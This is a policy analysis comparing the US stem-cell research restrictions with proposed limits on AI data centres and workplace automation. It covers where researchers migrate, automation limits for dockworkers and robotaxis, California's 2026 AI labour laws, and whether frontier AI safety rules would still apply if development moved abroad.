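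The rule did not make any research illegal, and companies, charities and states could still pay for it. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) thought that private money roughly matched federal money in the following years. But scientists who used private money for newer lines and federal money for approved ones had to run two separate laboratories.

The federal offer also covered fewer stem cell lines than Bush had announced. He had said that more than 60 would qualify, but five years later the NIH listed only 21, according to Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006). Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made the results harder to use in medicine, and some lines developed abnormalities as they aged.

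### How far American research fell behind

*An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found 132 papers published from November 1998 to the end of 2004 that had used or created human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, American scientists published significantly fewer of these papers than scientists elsewhere. Of 108 papers from 2002 to 2004 rated by journal influence, 32 had only American authors, 53 had only foreign authors and 23 came from international teams. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average. American institutions kept joining the field, making up 32 of the 74 that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004.

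Only 19 of the 132 papers used or created lines that the NIH had not approved. Most foreign scientists were therefore using cells that American scientists could also have used with federal grants, so the ban on funding newer lines can explain only part of the gap. Uncertainty about the policy and the difficulty of raising private money may have mattered more.

The count covers no other fields, so it can't show whether American scientists were losing ground in biology generally. Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* summarises a study that found American scientists wrote 46% of papers in molecular biology but only 36% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Britain, which had permissive rules, produced more than its usual share of the stem cell papers.

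Furman and colleagues made the most careful estimate. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the rule, and 51 on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. The rule did not affect research on RNA interference. Scientists usually cite the work they build on, so the researchers counted separately how often later authors in the United States and elsewhere cited each group of papers. If American citations fell further behind foreign ones for the stem-cell papers than for the RNA interference papers, the rule was the likely cause.

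By this measure, American research on human embryonic stem cells ran 35% to 40% below the expected level after the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. American work partly recovered between 2004 and 2007, even though the rule stayed in force until President Obama overturned it in 2009. Research at the leading universities recovered almost completely. The shortfall was also smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners than for other American papers.

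The 35% to 40% figure may overstate the American loss because it compares American output with foreign output. If a project moved from California to Britain, American output would fall and foreign output would rise, so the measured gap would widen by more than the United States lost.

Ending the restriction did not quickly restore the American position. *The race is on*, a later count of papers, found that American publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010 and fell in 2010. More countries had built up their own research by then.

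### Who left and who adapted

A falling American share could mean that biologists emigrated, that they changed subject, or that foreign laboratories grew faster. The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California at San Francisco for Britain in 2001. The Daily Northwestern's *Stem cell scientists may look overseas* (2002) cited his move when reporting fears of a brain drain. But Pedersen had decided to leave before Bush announced the rule, and he blamed political uncertainty. Hoechst's board had likewise turned away from Germany before the country had a law on genetic engineering.

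In the autumn of 2005, Levine surveyed 365 stem-cell scientists in the United States, and a few months later 1,029 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields. Among lab heads, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. State law also seemed to matter, since stem-cell scientists in restrictive states rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for the answers of other biologists in those states.

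California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes Levine's finding that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. The figures count offers rather than moves, and universities compete for people in a promising new field whatever the government does. Only about a third of the stem-cell scientists replied, and those angry about the policy may have been more likely to reply.

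The addresses on scientists' papers are better evidence of who moved abroad. Moves abroad by human embryonic stem cell researchers rose in 2003, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance and soon reversed.

Researchers probably adjusted more by changing their work at home than by moving abroad. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I'm limiting my effort in this field", because raising private money and running a separate laboratory took too much time. Other biologists could switch to adult or animal stem cells, which the rule did not restrict. Furman and colleagues thought this so likely that they did not use those fields as their main comparison.

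Scientists could also find a partner in a country with looser rules, such as Israel or Britain, and leave the restricted part of the work to the partner's laboratory. These partnerships moved some of the research abroad while the American scientist stayed home, so a count of emigrants would not include it.

### California and Singapore

In November 2004 Californians voted by 59% to 41% for Proposition 71, which promised about $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the money, and the state's new institute awarded its first grants, totalling $12.1 million, in April 2006. New Jersey, Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland set up smaller programmes.

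California quickly became the most attractive destination for stem-cell scientists. It accounted for 34% of the job offers they reported to Levine, compared with 11% of those that other biomedical researchers reported. Massachusetts came second with about 10%, according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*. Among embryonic stem-cell researchers who left a city outside California, the share who went to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%. Moves abroad became rarer over the same period. California seems to have drawn scientists from other states, and it probably kept some from leaving the country.

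But Proposition 71 cannot explain why American research began to recover in 2004, because neither California nor New Jersey had funded any research by then. Private donations are a better explanation, since Harvard and other leading universities began raising them soon after Bush's speech. This also fits the finding that leading universities recovered best.

California could replace the federal money because Washington had not banned the research. No state could get round a national moratorium on data centres by spending its own money.

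To attract scientists from abroad, Singapore permitted research on embryonic stem cells, opened a large biomedical campus called Biopolis in 2003, and recruited well-known foreign scientists. According to BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?*, some came from Britain. Britain's rules were among the most permissive, so these scientists are very unlikely to have moved to escape strict rules. Money and facilities probably attracted them.

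*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies predicted which countries these scientists wanted to work in. But among biomedical researchers in the United States, China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

### Fraud in Seoul and clinics abroad

South Korea was another country with permissive rules. In 2004 and 2005, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported in the journal Science that his team had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. In the second paper, he claimed the cells matched individual patients. Investigators at his university found that the team had fabricated its results, and Science retracted both papers in January 2006.

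Britain, Israel and Sweden also allowed the research and had no comparable scandal, and scientists in strictly regulated countries fabricate results too, so it would be a mistake to blame the fraud on loose funding rules. But the fraud weakens the argument Americans made at the time that the United States was falling behind. Owen-Smith and McCormick noted that foreign successes had heightened this fear, and Hwang's had been among the most famous.

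During the same decade, clinics in China and elsewhere sold stem-cell injections to foreign patients without good evidence that they worked. Most used adult, fetal or umbilical-cord cells, not embryonic lines, so the American limit on research money is unlikely to have caused the trade. Clinics in the United States later sold similar treatments in large numbers. The patients who went abroad for treatments that regulators at home had not approved are more like AI users than AI researchers, though people can use a foreign AI service without travelling.

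### Where AI researchers train and work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 authors of papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It defines researchers' origin as the country where they earned their first degree. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives comparable figures for 2019 from a sample of 675 authors.

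| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, work there | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The last two rows suggest that China gained mostly by educating many more researchers and keeping them, rather than through an exodus from the United States. Multiplying those rows shows that researchers with a first degree from China who worked outside it made up 18% of all authors in 2019, 20% in 2022 and 18% in 2025. That share barely changed while the conference grew. Nearly all of the 41% working in China took their first degree there, since 69% of 57% is 39%.

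The conference is also an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Peking University replaced Google as the top institution between 2022 and 2025, perhaps partly because companies now publish less of their best work. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many important researchers who rarely appear at such conferences.

The most widely quoted figure, the Carnegie Endowment's 30-to-1 ratio, does not count people who return to China. It compares researchers of Chinese origin in the United States with researchers of American origin in China, so it leaves out someone who left Beijing for a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then went home. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes it instead as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America.

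Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Historically, about 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate have stayed. The visa delays, espionage cases and pandemic travel bans of those years therefore seem to have had little effect on whether these researchers stayed. But the study could not include students who decided never to come.

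A few of those who went back have been very influential. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he had interned at Google and Meta, and that Apple wanted to hire him. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would regret it for life if he did not try to start his own company.

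The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) examined 356 researchers credited on the Chinese company DeepSeek's main papers. Among the 271 whose career history was available, 53.5% had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Most of the 80 with some American experience were in China at the time of the study. DeepSeek's example shows that a company can build strong models mainly with people who have never worked in America. It doesn't show that most Chinese researchers leave the United States, because anyone who stayed at Google, for example, would not have written a DeepSeek paper.

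News reports of individual researchers leaving have the same weakness as the story of Pedersen's departure. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) covers several fields and does not compare the ten with the numbers who stayed or moved the other way.

### Visas and foreign employers

Visa rules affect researchers more directly than any ban on data centres would. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded by American universities, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). In 2020 the first Trump administration suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, and said that employers had used the programme to replace American workers. Fear of job losses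 has already led to a rule that can keep AI researchers out, though the fear was of losing jobs to foreign workers rather than to AI.

The effect of the newer restrictions can't be measured yet, because many of the researchers at the 2025 conference chose where to study or work years earlier. The effect of the older restrictions is also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment thinks more Chinese researchers stay home partly because visas are harder to get and partly because China's AI industry now offers them good jobs. Damien Ma, who co-wrote its study, called that industry "formidable" in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

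Other countries are recruiting too. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), but it still attracts few foreigners. Europe has become a slightly more attractive place to work since 2022, but it keeps only 60% of the researchers it educates, compared with 77% in South Korea and 89% in the United States. Singapore's two main universities now rank 13th and 16th in the world for AI talent, up from 25th and 29th.

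The Gulf states offer money and chips. Abu Dhabi founded a university devoted to AI in 2019 and hired its president from Carnegie Mellon. In 2025 the university opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, which suggests that even a rich employer may find it easier to go where researchers already live than to persuade them all to move.

### Whether a backlash would make AI researchers leave

When Levine asked heads of stem-cell laboratories for the most important factor in a decision to move, 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators and only 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research. The quality of facilities also scored highly. But money could still make scientists more interested in moving. Scientists outside New Jersey rated their interest in working there at 3.0 out of ten if the state rejected a $380 million plan for buildings and research, and at 6.9 if the plan passed.

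AI researchers probably care about similar things, though they need compute rather than laboratories and can use it from a distance. Pay matters too. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who can choose between such employers in California has little reason to leave just because Ohio bans data centres.

The 2026 measures also affect AI researchers much less than Bush's rule affected biologists. Academic biologists depended on federal grants, whereas investors and customers pay for frontier AI.

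The Sanders bill would be a closer parallel, because it would let companies keep using their existing data centres, much as Bush let scientists keep using old cell lines. Both get worse with age, or at least fall behind what is available abroad. If AI researchers responded as the biologists did, most would stay. Some would turn to work that needs fewer chips, and others would collaborate with foreign teams. Researchers at the richest companies would probably lose least, because their employers could outbid universities and start-ups for the remaining compute.

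The stem-cell comparison could also understate the risk. Stem-cell research in 2001 was a small academic field, and no foreign country offered much more money than the United States. If a long national halt convinced investors that American companies could no longer build better models, salaries in the United States might fall while employers elsewhere raised theirs, and researchers might then move abroad. Chinese nationals would probably be among the first to go, because China already has strong employers for them.

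## Whether limits on automating work move the work elsewhere

A limit on using AI gives developers hardly any reason to move, but the work it is meant to protect can still move abroad. If an insurer in Ohio sends its claims handling abroad, Ohio imports the result, much as Europe imports feed from GM crops that its own farmers don't grow. How well a limit protects jobs therefore depends largely on whether someone elsewhere can do the work and sell it back. It also depends on whether the rule covers only employers in Ohio or anyone who serves customers there, including foreign suppliers.

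### Dockworkers

American dockworkers have a contract with one of the clearest limits on automation. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025), their union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, announced on 25 February 2025 that nearly 99% of voting members had ratified a six-year agreement, which runs until 30 September 2030. It covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports from Boston to Texas and raises their pay by 62%, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. The agreement bars employers from introducing fully automated terminals or equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction" (Supply Chain Dive, 2025).

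Ports can still add semi-automated cranes. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that employers must add one job for each one, including those already in place. The Port of Virginia has 116 and intends to buy 36 more, so it would eventually have to add 152 jobs. Even with those jobs, the port would need less labour than it would without the technology, and in New Jersey the new workers will maintain the cranes instead of operating them.

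Ports can lose work to each other, because a shipping company can send a container bound for Ohio through New York, Los Angeles or Canada. The contract limits this by setting the same terms at all 14 ports. But Los Angeles and Long Beach, where dockworkers belong to a different union, already have automated terminals. It is hard to tell whether the automation clause has diverted any cargo there, because the same contract made labour much more expensive and tariffs were disrupting trade in the same months. The clause alone has probably diverted little cargo so far, since the ports it covers can still buy the kind of crane that Virginia wanted.

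The Los Angeles terminals also show how hard it is to count the jobs automation affects. According to S&P Global, a video criticising automation claimed it had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs in the two ports. Maersk, the Danish shipping company the video attacked, cited employers' figures in which the number of dockworkers there had grown. Both claims could be true if growth in cargo added more jobs than automation removed.

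### Driverless taxis

A taxi ride is much harder to import. Opposition to driverless taxis is also more openly about jobs than opposition to data centres. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) cites research from the University of California, San Diego, which found that people worry more about job losses from robotaxis than about safety, and that 85% said driverless cars would put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work.

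Several places have kept driverless taxis out or tried to. In October 2025 Boston councillors proposed banning them until the city had studied the effect on drivers' jobs, and then requiring a human operator in every car, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). This was still a proposal in March 2026. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan to let companies apply to run driverless services outside New York City. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, had opposed the plan because driverless services could replace some of them.

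By May, bills to allow more driverless cars had stalled in at least eight states, including Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) attributes this to groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The groups campaigned on job losses, road safety and local control.

The Minneapolis City Council went furthest, passing rules that would have required a human safety monitor in every driverless taxi. Supporters said this would protect thousands of jobs. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rules, calling them a back-door ban. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that seven council members voted to override the veto on 15 October, two fewer than needed.

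Meanwhile Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, grew quickly in other places. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, which brought it to 14 cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*), and in Las Vegas two weeks later. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It plans to start in Munich and Tokyo in 2027. Its expansion to London has been slower, and by mid-September it still had no permit for a service it had scheduled for that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*).

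New York's refusal to allow robotaxis probably diverted little of Waymo's expansion to other cities. Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* reported in February that Waymo already planned to enter 20 cities that year, including Orlando and Nashville, so the refusal did not send it there. If cars were scarce, the refusal may have brought some to other cities sooner. The blocked rides did not move, since a passenger in Boston still needs a driver in Boston. While such a limit lasts, it protects local drivers almost completely, but passengers face higher fares or longer waits.

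The refusals also gave Waymo no reason to move its engineers out of California, because it could improve its software there and sell rides in any city that allowed them.

### What California passed

California adopted the broadest set of workplace limits in 2026. Labour leaders had told Governor Gavin Newsom that their support for any presidential bid depended partly on nine AI bills. Seven became law, and Newsom vetoed two that would have protected health care workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the main laws the first of their kind in the country. The table describes six of the laws that unions sponsored and gives a judgement, based on their terms, of whether employers could still move the work.

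| Law | What it requires | Could the work leave California? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Human oversight when an employer uses AI to fire or discipline someone | Yes |
| SB 951 | Notice to workers when AI causes a mass layoff | Yes, after the notice |
| SB 928 | No replacement of California State University faculty with AI | Only online teaching |
| AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors must be people | Hardly any |
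| AB 1609 | Large companies must let customers reach a human | Yes |
| AB 1979 | AI may not independently do clinical work that needs a licence | Hardly any bedside care |

The laws that most directly reserve jobs for people cover public universities and schools. Limits on private employers mostly concern how they use AI to manage people. SB 947 stops a company from relying solely on AI to dismiss a worker, but a human manager can still decide to replace a whole department with software. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 as too broad.

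SB 951 was stronger in April, when it would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before technology displaced a specified number of workers, and barred them from discharging those workers in the meantime (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026). The federation's summary of the signed law includes only more information about layoffs caused by AI and a state study of AI's effect on hiring, neither of which requires employers to keep workers.

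### Call centres and hospital wards

In an example with invented numbers, a company answers its customers' calls from an office in Fresno, California, for $8 a call. Agents abroad would cost $9 a call, counting the customers the company would lose through worse service, so it stays in Fresno. AI tools then cut the cost to $4 in Fresno and $5 abroad. If California allows the tools, the company stays in Fresno with fewer staff. If California bans AI in the state's call centres, Fresno still costs $8, so the company moves every call abroad and Fresno loses all of the jobs instead of some.

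A hospital in the same city can't move its ward work elsewhere. If AI could take over part of a nurse's work on a ward and the state forbids it, the hospital must either pay nurses to do that work or treat fewer patients, because staff in Manila can't turn a patient in bed. A few patients might travel elsewhere for planned operations, but otherwise the limit protects the nurses' jobs at the expense of patients and insurers.

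California's laws fit this contrast fairly well, although AB 1609 is cleverer than a ban on AI in call centres. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text that Newsom signed on 28 September. If a customer asks for a human, a company with more than $500 million in national revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law protects customers whose account address is in California, so a company cannot avoid it by moving the call centre.

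AB 1609 may save call-centre jobs without keeping them in California. Any natural person who works for the company as an employee, contractor or representative counts under the law, even if they live outside the United States. An agent in Manila who reads out AI-drafted answers would seem to qualify. The business lobby CalChamber (2026) said that an earlier draft would impose "massive costs", and a company that wants to reduce those costs has a reason to hire where wages are low.

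California has dealt with this problem before, but only for its own services. According to a California Assembly analysis of a 2025 bill, the state restricted the outsourcing of call centres that handled food benefits after two governors' administrations had approved foreign contractors for them. The bill sought to extend those protections to replacement by AI. A state can set such terms for call centres it pays for, but it would find it much harder to stop a private bank from hiring abroad.

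AB 1979 gives nurses stronger protection. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices may not let AI independently perform, or direct unlicensed staff to perform, any clinical function that legally requires a licensed professional. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, while hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it. The law doesn't cover documentation or routine messages that need no professional judgement, so hospitals can still automate that part of a nurse's work or send it abroad. AB 1609 also exempts hospitals' calls about appointments and billing, so the staff who book appointments have almost no legal protection from AI.

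### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Workers can also get around a limit without moving. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded. The ban was not a response to job losses, but it is one of the few cases in which a rich democracy suddenly took a general AI tool away from its workers.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported a fall in output only among Italian users who listed an employer, whose chance of publishing a finished version of a program dropped by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of their coding showed no significant change.

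*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces the economists' first version, found no significant change in overall output. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and tested whether users' activity changed differently in Italy between the four working days before the ban and the four afterwards. Italians resolved fewer reported problems in code, but less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down.

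That last result is fragile because it weakens when the economists correct for testing many outcomes at once, and because they judged experience by the age of a user's account. Programmers could also keep using other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot. A worker who lost every AI model in 2026 would lose far more than an Italian programmer who lost ChatGPT in 2023.

The evidence that people evaded the ban is stronger, and it is the same in both versions. Virtual private networks (VPNs) hide a user's location from websites by routing traffic through another place. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52.2 points above the level the economists expected based on other EU countries. Over the week it averaged 20.6 points above. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9.4%. People who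 searched for a VPN may not have used one, and the Tor figures do not show what people did with it, but the timing is consistent with people evading the ban.

Evasion would be less of a problem for a law on employers. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, and a regulator can much more easily inspect a bank that has replaced its staff than find a programmer using a chatbot at home. The Italian case is therefore better evidence about bans on personal access than about limits on replacing workers.

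### What lost customers would mean for training

Limits on use would affect frontier developers mainly through their income. Developers spend part of what customers pay them on chips and training, and they borrow and raise money against future sales. If employers in a large market are not allowed to replace staff with AI, they will buy less of it, wherever the developer is based. Limits on use could therefore slow frontier AI development without moving it abroad.

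Public figures for frontier developers' revenue by region are scarce, so the size of the effect has to come from an example. Let s be the share of a developer's revenue that comes from the restricted market, q the share of those sales that the limit prevents, and T the time in which the developer's revenue doubles. Then

loss = s × q  
delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − loss))

The delay is how much longer the developer takes to reach any given revenue. If the market provides 40% of the developer's revenue and the limit prevents 15% of sales there, the developer loses 6% of its revenue. If the market provides 60% and the limit prevents half of sales there, the developer loses 30%.

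| Revenue lost | Delay if revenue doubles every year | Delay if revenue doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 month | 3 months |
| 15% | 3 months | 8 months |
| 30% | 6 months | 19 months |

The laws that California passed in 2026 probably belong below the first row, since they leave companies free to buy AI for most purposes. The effect would start to matter if the United States or the EU restricted companies in many industries from replacing staff with AI, and would matter much more once growth had slowed. Even then, employers would spend some of the money on AI that helps the staff they had to keep.

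Lost revenue is also only a rough guide to lost training. Serving customers uses chips, so if a limit reduced use, a developer short of computing power could train on the freed chips and might even finish its next model sooner. But it would have less money to buy chips later. Investors might react sooner than customers, because much of what they pay for is the expectation that AI will one day do a large share of people's work. Transport Topics reported that after New York's decision on robotaxis, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 1% and soon recovered, but robotaxis in one state are a tiny part of Alphabet's business. A national limit on automating office work would threaten a much larger share of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

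Even if an American limit applied equally to American and Chinese developers, it would cost the American ones more because they sell far more in the United States. Chinese developers would keep their home market and could go on spending what they earned there. For people who worry mainly about China, a strict limit on use in America would therefore have much the same drawback as a halt to construction, though it would take effect more slowly.

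## What relocation would do to safety regulation

Some AI safety rules would still apply to a developer that moved abroad, as limits on using AI would, while others would not. If a halt to construction moved an American training run to Abu Dhabi, the effect on safety would depend largely on whether the rules apply to the company that trains the model, the market where it sells the model, the training site or the chips.

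### Developer, market, site and chip

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) regulates frontier developers, defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". That definition has no condition about where the training happened or where the company has its head office. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The law has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

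New York's RAISE Act borrows most of this wording but applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", according to the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026). From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the territorial limit could help the law withstand a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts how far states can burden trade across their borders. California's law reaches further but lacks that protection.

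The EU's AI Act is a market-access rule. Article 2 covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable Graylin and Rosenwasser give. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered at all.

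A developer that moved a data centre abroad would escape American rules on the site, but those rules cover air, water, noise and power, and contain almost nothing about AI safety. To judge whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator needs the model and the developer's records, which the developer can provide from anywhere. The building matters mainly because someone who gets into it might steal the model's weights.

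Moving AI development abroad can add rules, because exporting advanced American chips can require a licence. A company can install Nvidia's best chips in Texas without one, whereas shipments to the Gulf have come with conditions. When the White House announced an AI partnership with the UAE in May 2025, it said the Emirates would align their national security rules with America's and prevent the diversion of American technology. That November, the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with a binding agreement that also included a commitment to develop AI responsibly, which the companies described only in general terms.

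These conditions are mostly meant to keep American technology away from China. They would make it harder for a Chinese company to get hold of the chips in Abu Dhabi, but would do little to stop an American company from training a dangerous model on them. They may also loosen now that the UAE is in the favoured group under the export rules.

### Which duties survive a move

If an American developer trained its next model in the Gulf and sold it in the United States and the EU, nearly every safety duty now in force would still apply. The company would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, the RAISE Act would cover the model once New Yorkers could use it, and the AI Act would cover it once it went on sale in the EU.

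The state laws would do less about theft, which is probably the main extra danger of training abroad. A developer would have to describe its security practices in its published plan, but both laws count the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. Otherwise, a developer would apparently not have to tell either state that its weights had been stolen from a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The same is true of a theft in Texas, but a foreign government and its contractors would have much better access to a site on their own territory. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice does ask its signatories to report stolen weights.

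Whistleblowers could also lose protection. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who manage serious risks and report dangers to the authorities. California's employment laws mainly protect people who work in California, so a safety engineer in Abu Dhabi might not be covered. A developer would probably limit this loss by keeping its safety staff in California, since few of them need to be near the chips.

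If the developer moved its head office to London, SB 53 would still formally cover it. A California court could easily enforce the law while the company had offices and customers in the state, but not if it had neither. The duty to report on internal use would probably be the hardest to enforce, because a state would be regulating private research in another country. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act would apply for as long as the company sold in those places. The RAISE Act also requires large developers to keep a current address for their principal place of business on file with the state, so the company would have to notify New York of its move.

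Federal officials would lose more, because much of their power over developers is informal. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' hacking abilities before release. They also report that the administration extended its June restrictions on Anthropic to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), developers now in effect need the administration's approval to release an advanced model, and a White House task force has told them to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Officials would find it harder to press a company in London to meet such demands, which gives a president another reason to stop companies from leaving.

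The laws would be weakest against a foreign rival that gained customers and published its models' weights. Both state laws treat publishing a model for others to copy as deploying it, so a Chinese developer whose model passed the computing threshold would have to publish a safety report. But it could easily ignore a $1 million penalty if it had no assets in the United States. Nobody else would take on its duties, because a company that only uses, hosts or licenses someone else's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A New York hospital could therefore run a Chinese model that nobody had assessed for catastrophic risk. The final RAISE Act also leaves out distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. The EU could order a developer to withdraw a model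 from the market, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

| Rule | American developer trains in the Gulf | Developer moves its head office to London | Foreign rival publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Applies | Applies, but harder to enforce | Applies to large models, but very hard to enforce |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Applies once the model reaches New York | Applies if the company sells there | Developer hard to reach, users exempt |
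| EU AI Act | Applies if the model goes on sale in the EU | Applies if the company sells there | Applies, but downloaded copies remain |
| American site permits | Host country's permits apply instead | No change | Never applied |
| American chip controls | Add conditions | Possibly stricter | Matter only if the rival needs American chips |

Only the last column involves a large loss of supervision, and it doesn't require any American company to move. An American rule could still contribute to that loss by slowing American developers while foreign ones continued.

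### Whether the likely hosts regulate less

The likely hosts for American compute have few binding rules on frontier AI. In 2024 the UAE published a charter of AI principles that carries no penalties. Saudi Arabia's data authority has issued ethics principles and guidance on generative AI. Malaysia adopted voluntary guidelines in September 2024 and then began to prepare a law. India's government told technology platforms in March 2024 to get permission before releasing untested models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later after start-ups objected. In November 2025 it recommended that the country rely on existing laws for the time being.

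None of these documents requires a developer to test a model for catastrophic risk. But Texas doesn't inspect training runs either, and the United States has no general federal law on frontier safety. Moving an American company's training from Texas to the UAE would therefore remove little existing protection. The move would matter more if Congress later gave federal officials the right to enter data centres and the UAE refused to let them in.

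A host country could also agree to apply the developer's home law. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let some data centres there operate under foreign law. The draft was mainly about whose courts and officials could demand data. If a similar arrangement covered safety inspections, the United States could still supervise a developer that moved to Saudi Arabia, as long as the Saudi government kept to the arrangement.

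China has the strictest rules of the five on public release. Every AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it launches. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, and their products must display the filing number. American developers could hardly move there, but China's rules matter because Chinese companies are the rivals most likely to gain from American restrictions.

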